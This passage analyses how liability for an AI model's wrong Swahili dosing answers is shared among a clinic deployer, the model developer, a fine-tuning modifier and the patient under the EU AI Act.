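In the clinic case, most of the responsibility moves to the deployer. The clinic knew what language its patients spoke, could have read the model card, and could have had a nurse approve each answer. If the messaging line counts as a high-risk medical device in the EU, the clinic has probably become its provider, even though it didn't change the model's parameters.

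The developer keeps some responsibility, and how much depends largely on what it knew and disclosed. If it had never tested Swahili and said so, the clinic had fair notice. But if it knew of frequent dosing errors, publishing a list of supported languages was not enough. The developer's share would also grow if the clinic used a hosted version, which the developer could monitor and filter.

A third company might have fine-tuned the model for Swahili before the clinic downloaded it. This modifier chose the language and made the answers more convincing, so it should have tested the doses or told the clinic plainly that it hadn't. It would almost certainly fall below the Commission's one-third threshold, but the patient could still sue it along with the others.

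In its own app, the developer is also the deployer, so it can share responsibility only with the user. It holds the logs, the controls and the only means of warning her. The AI Act doesn't treat people as deployers when they use a system for personal purposes, so asking about a painkiller gives her none of a provider's duties. Her share of responsibility becomes significant only if the app showed her a clear warning in Swahili about wrong doses and she took the tablets without checking.
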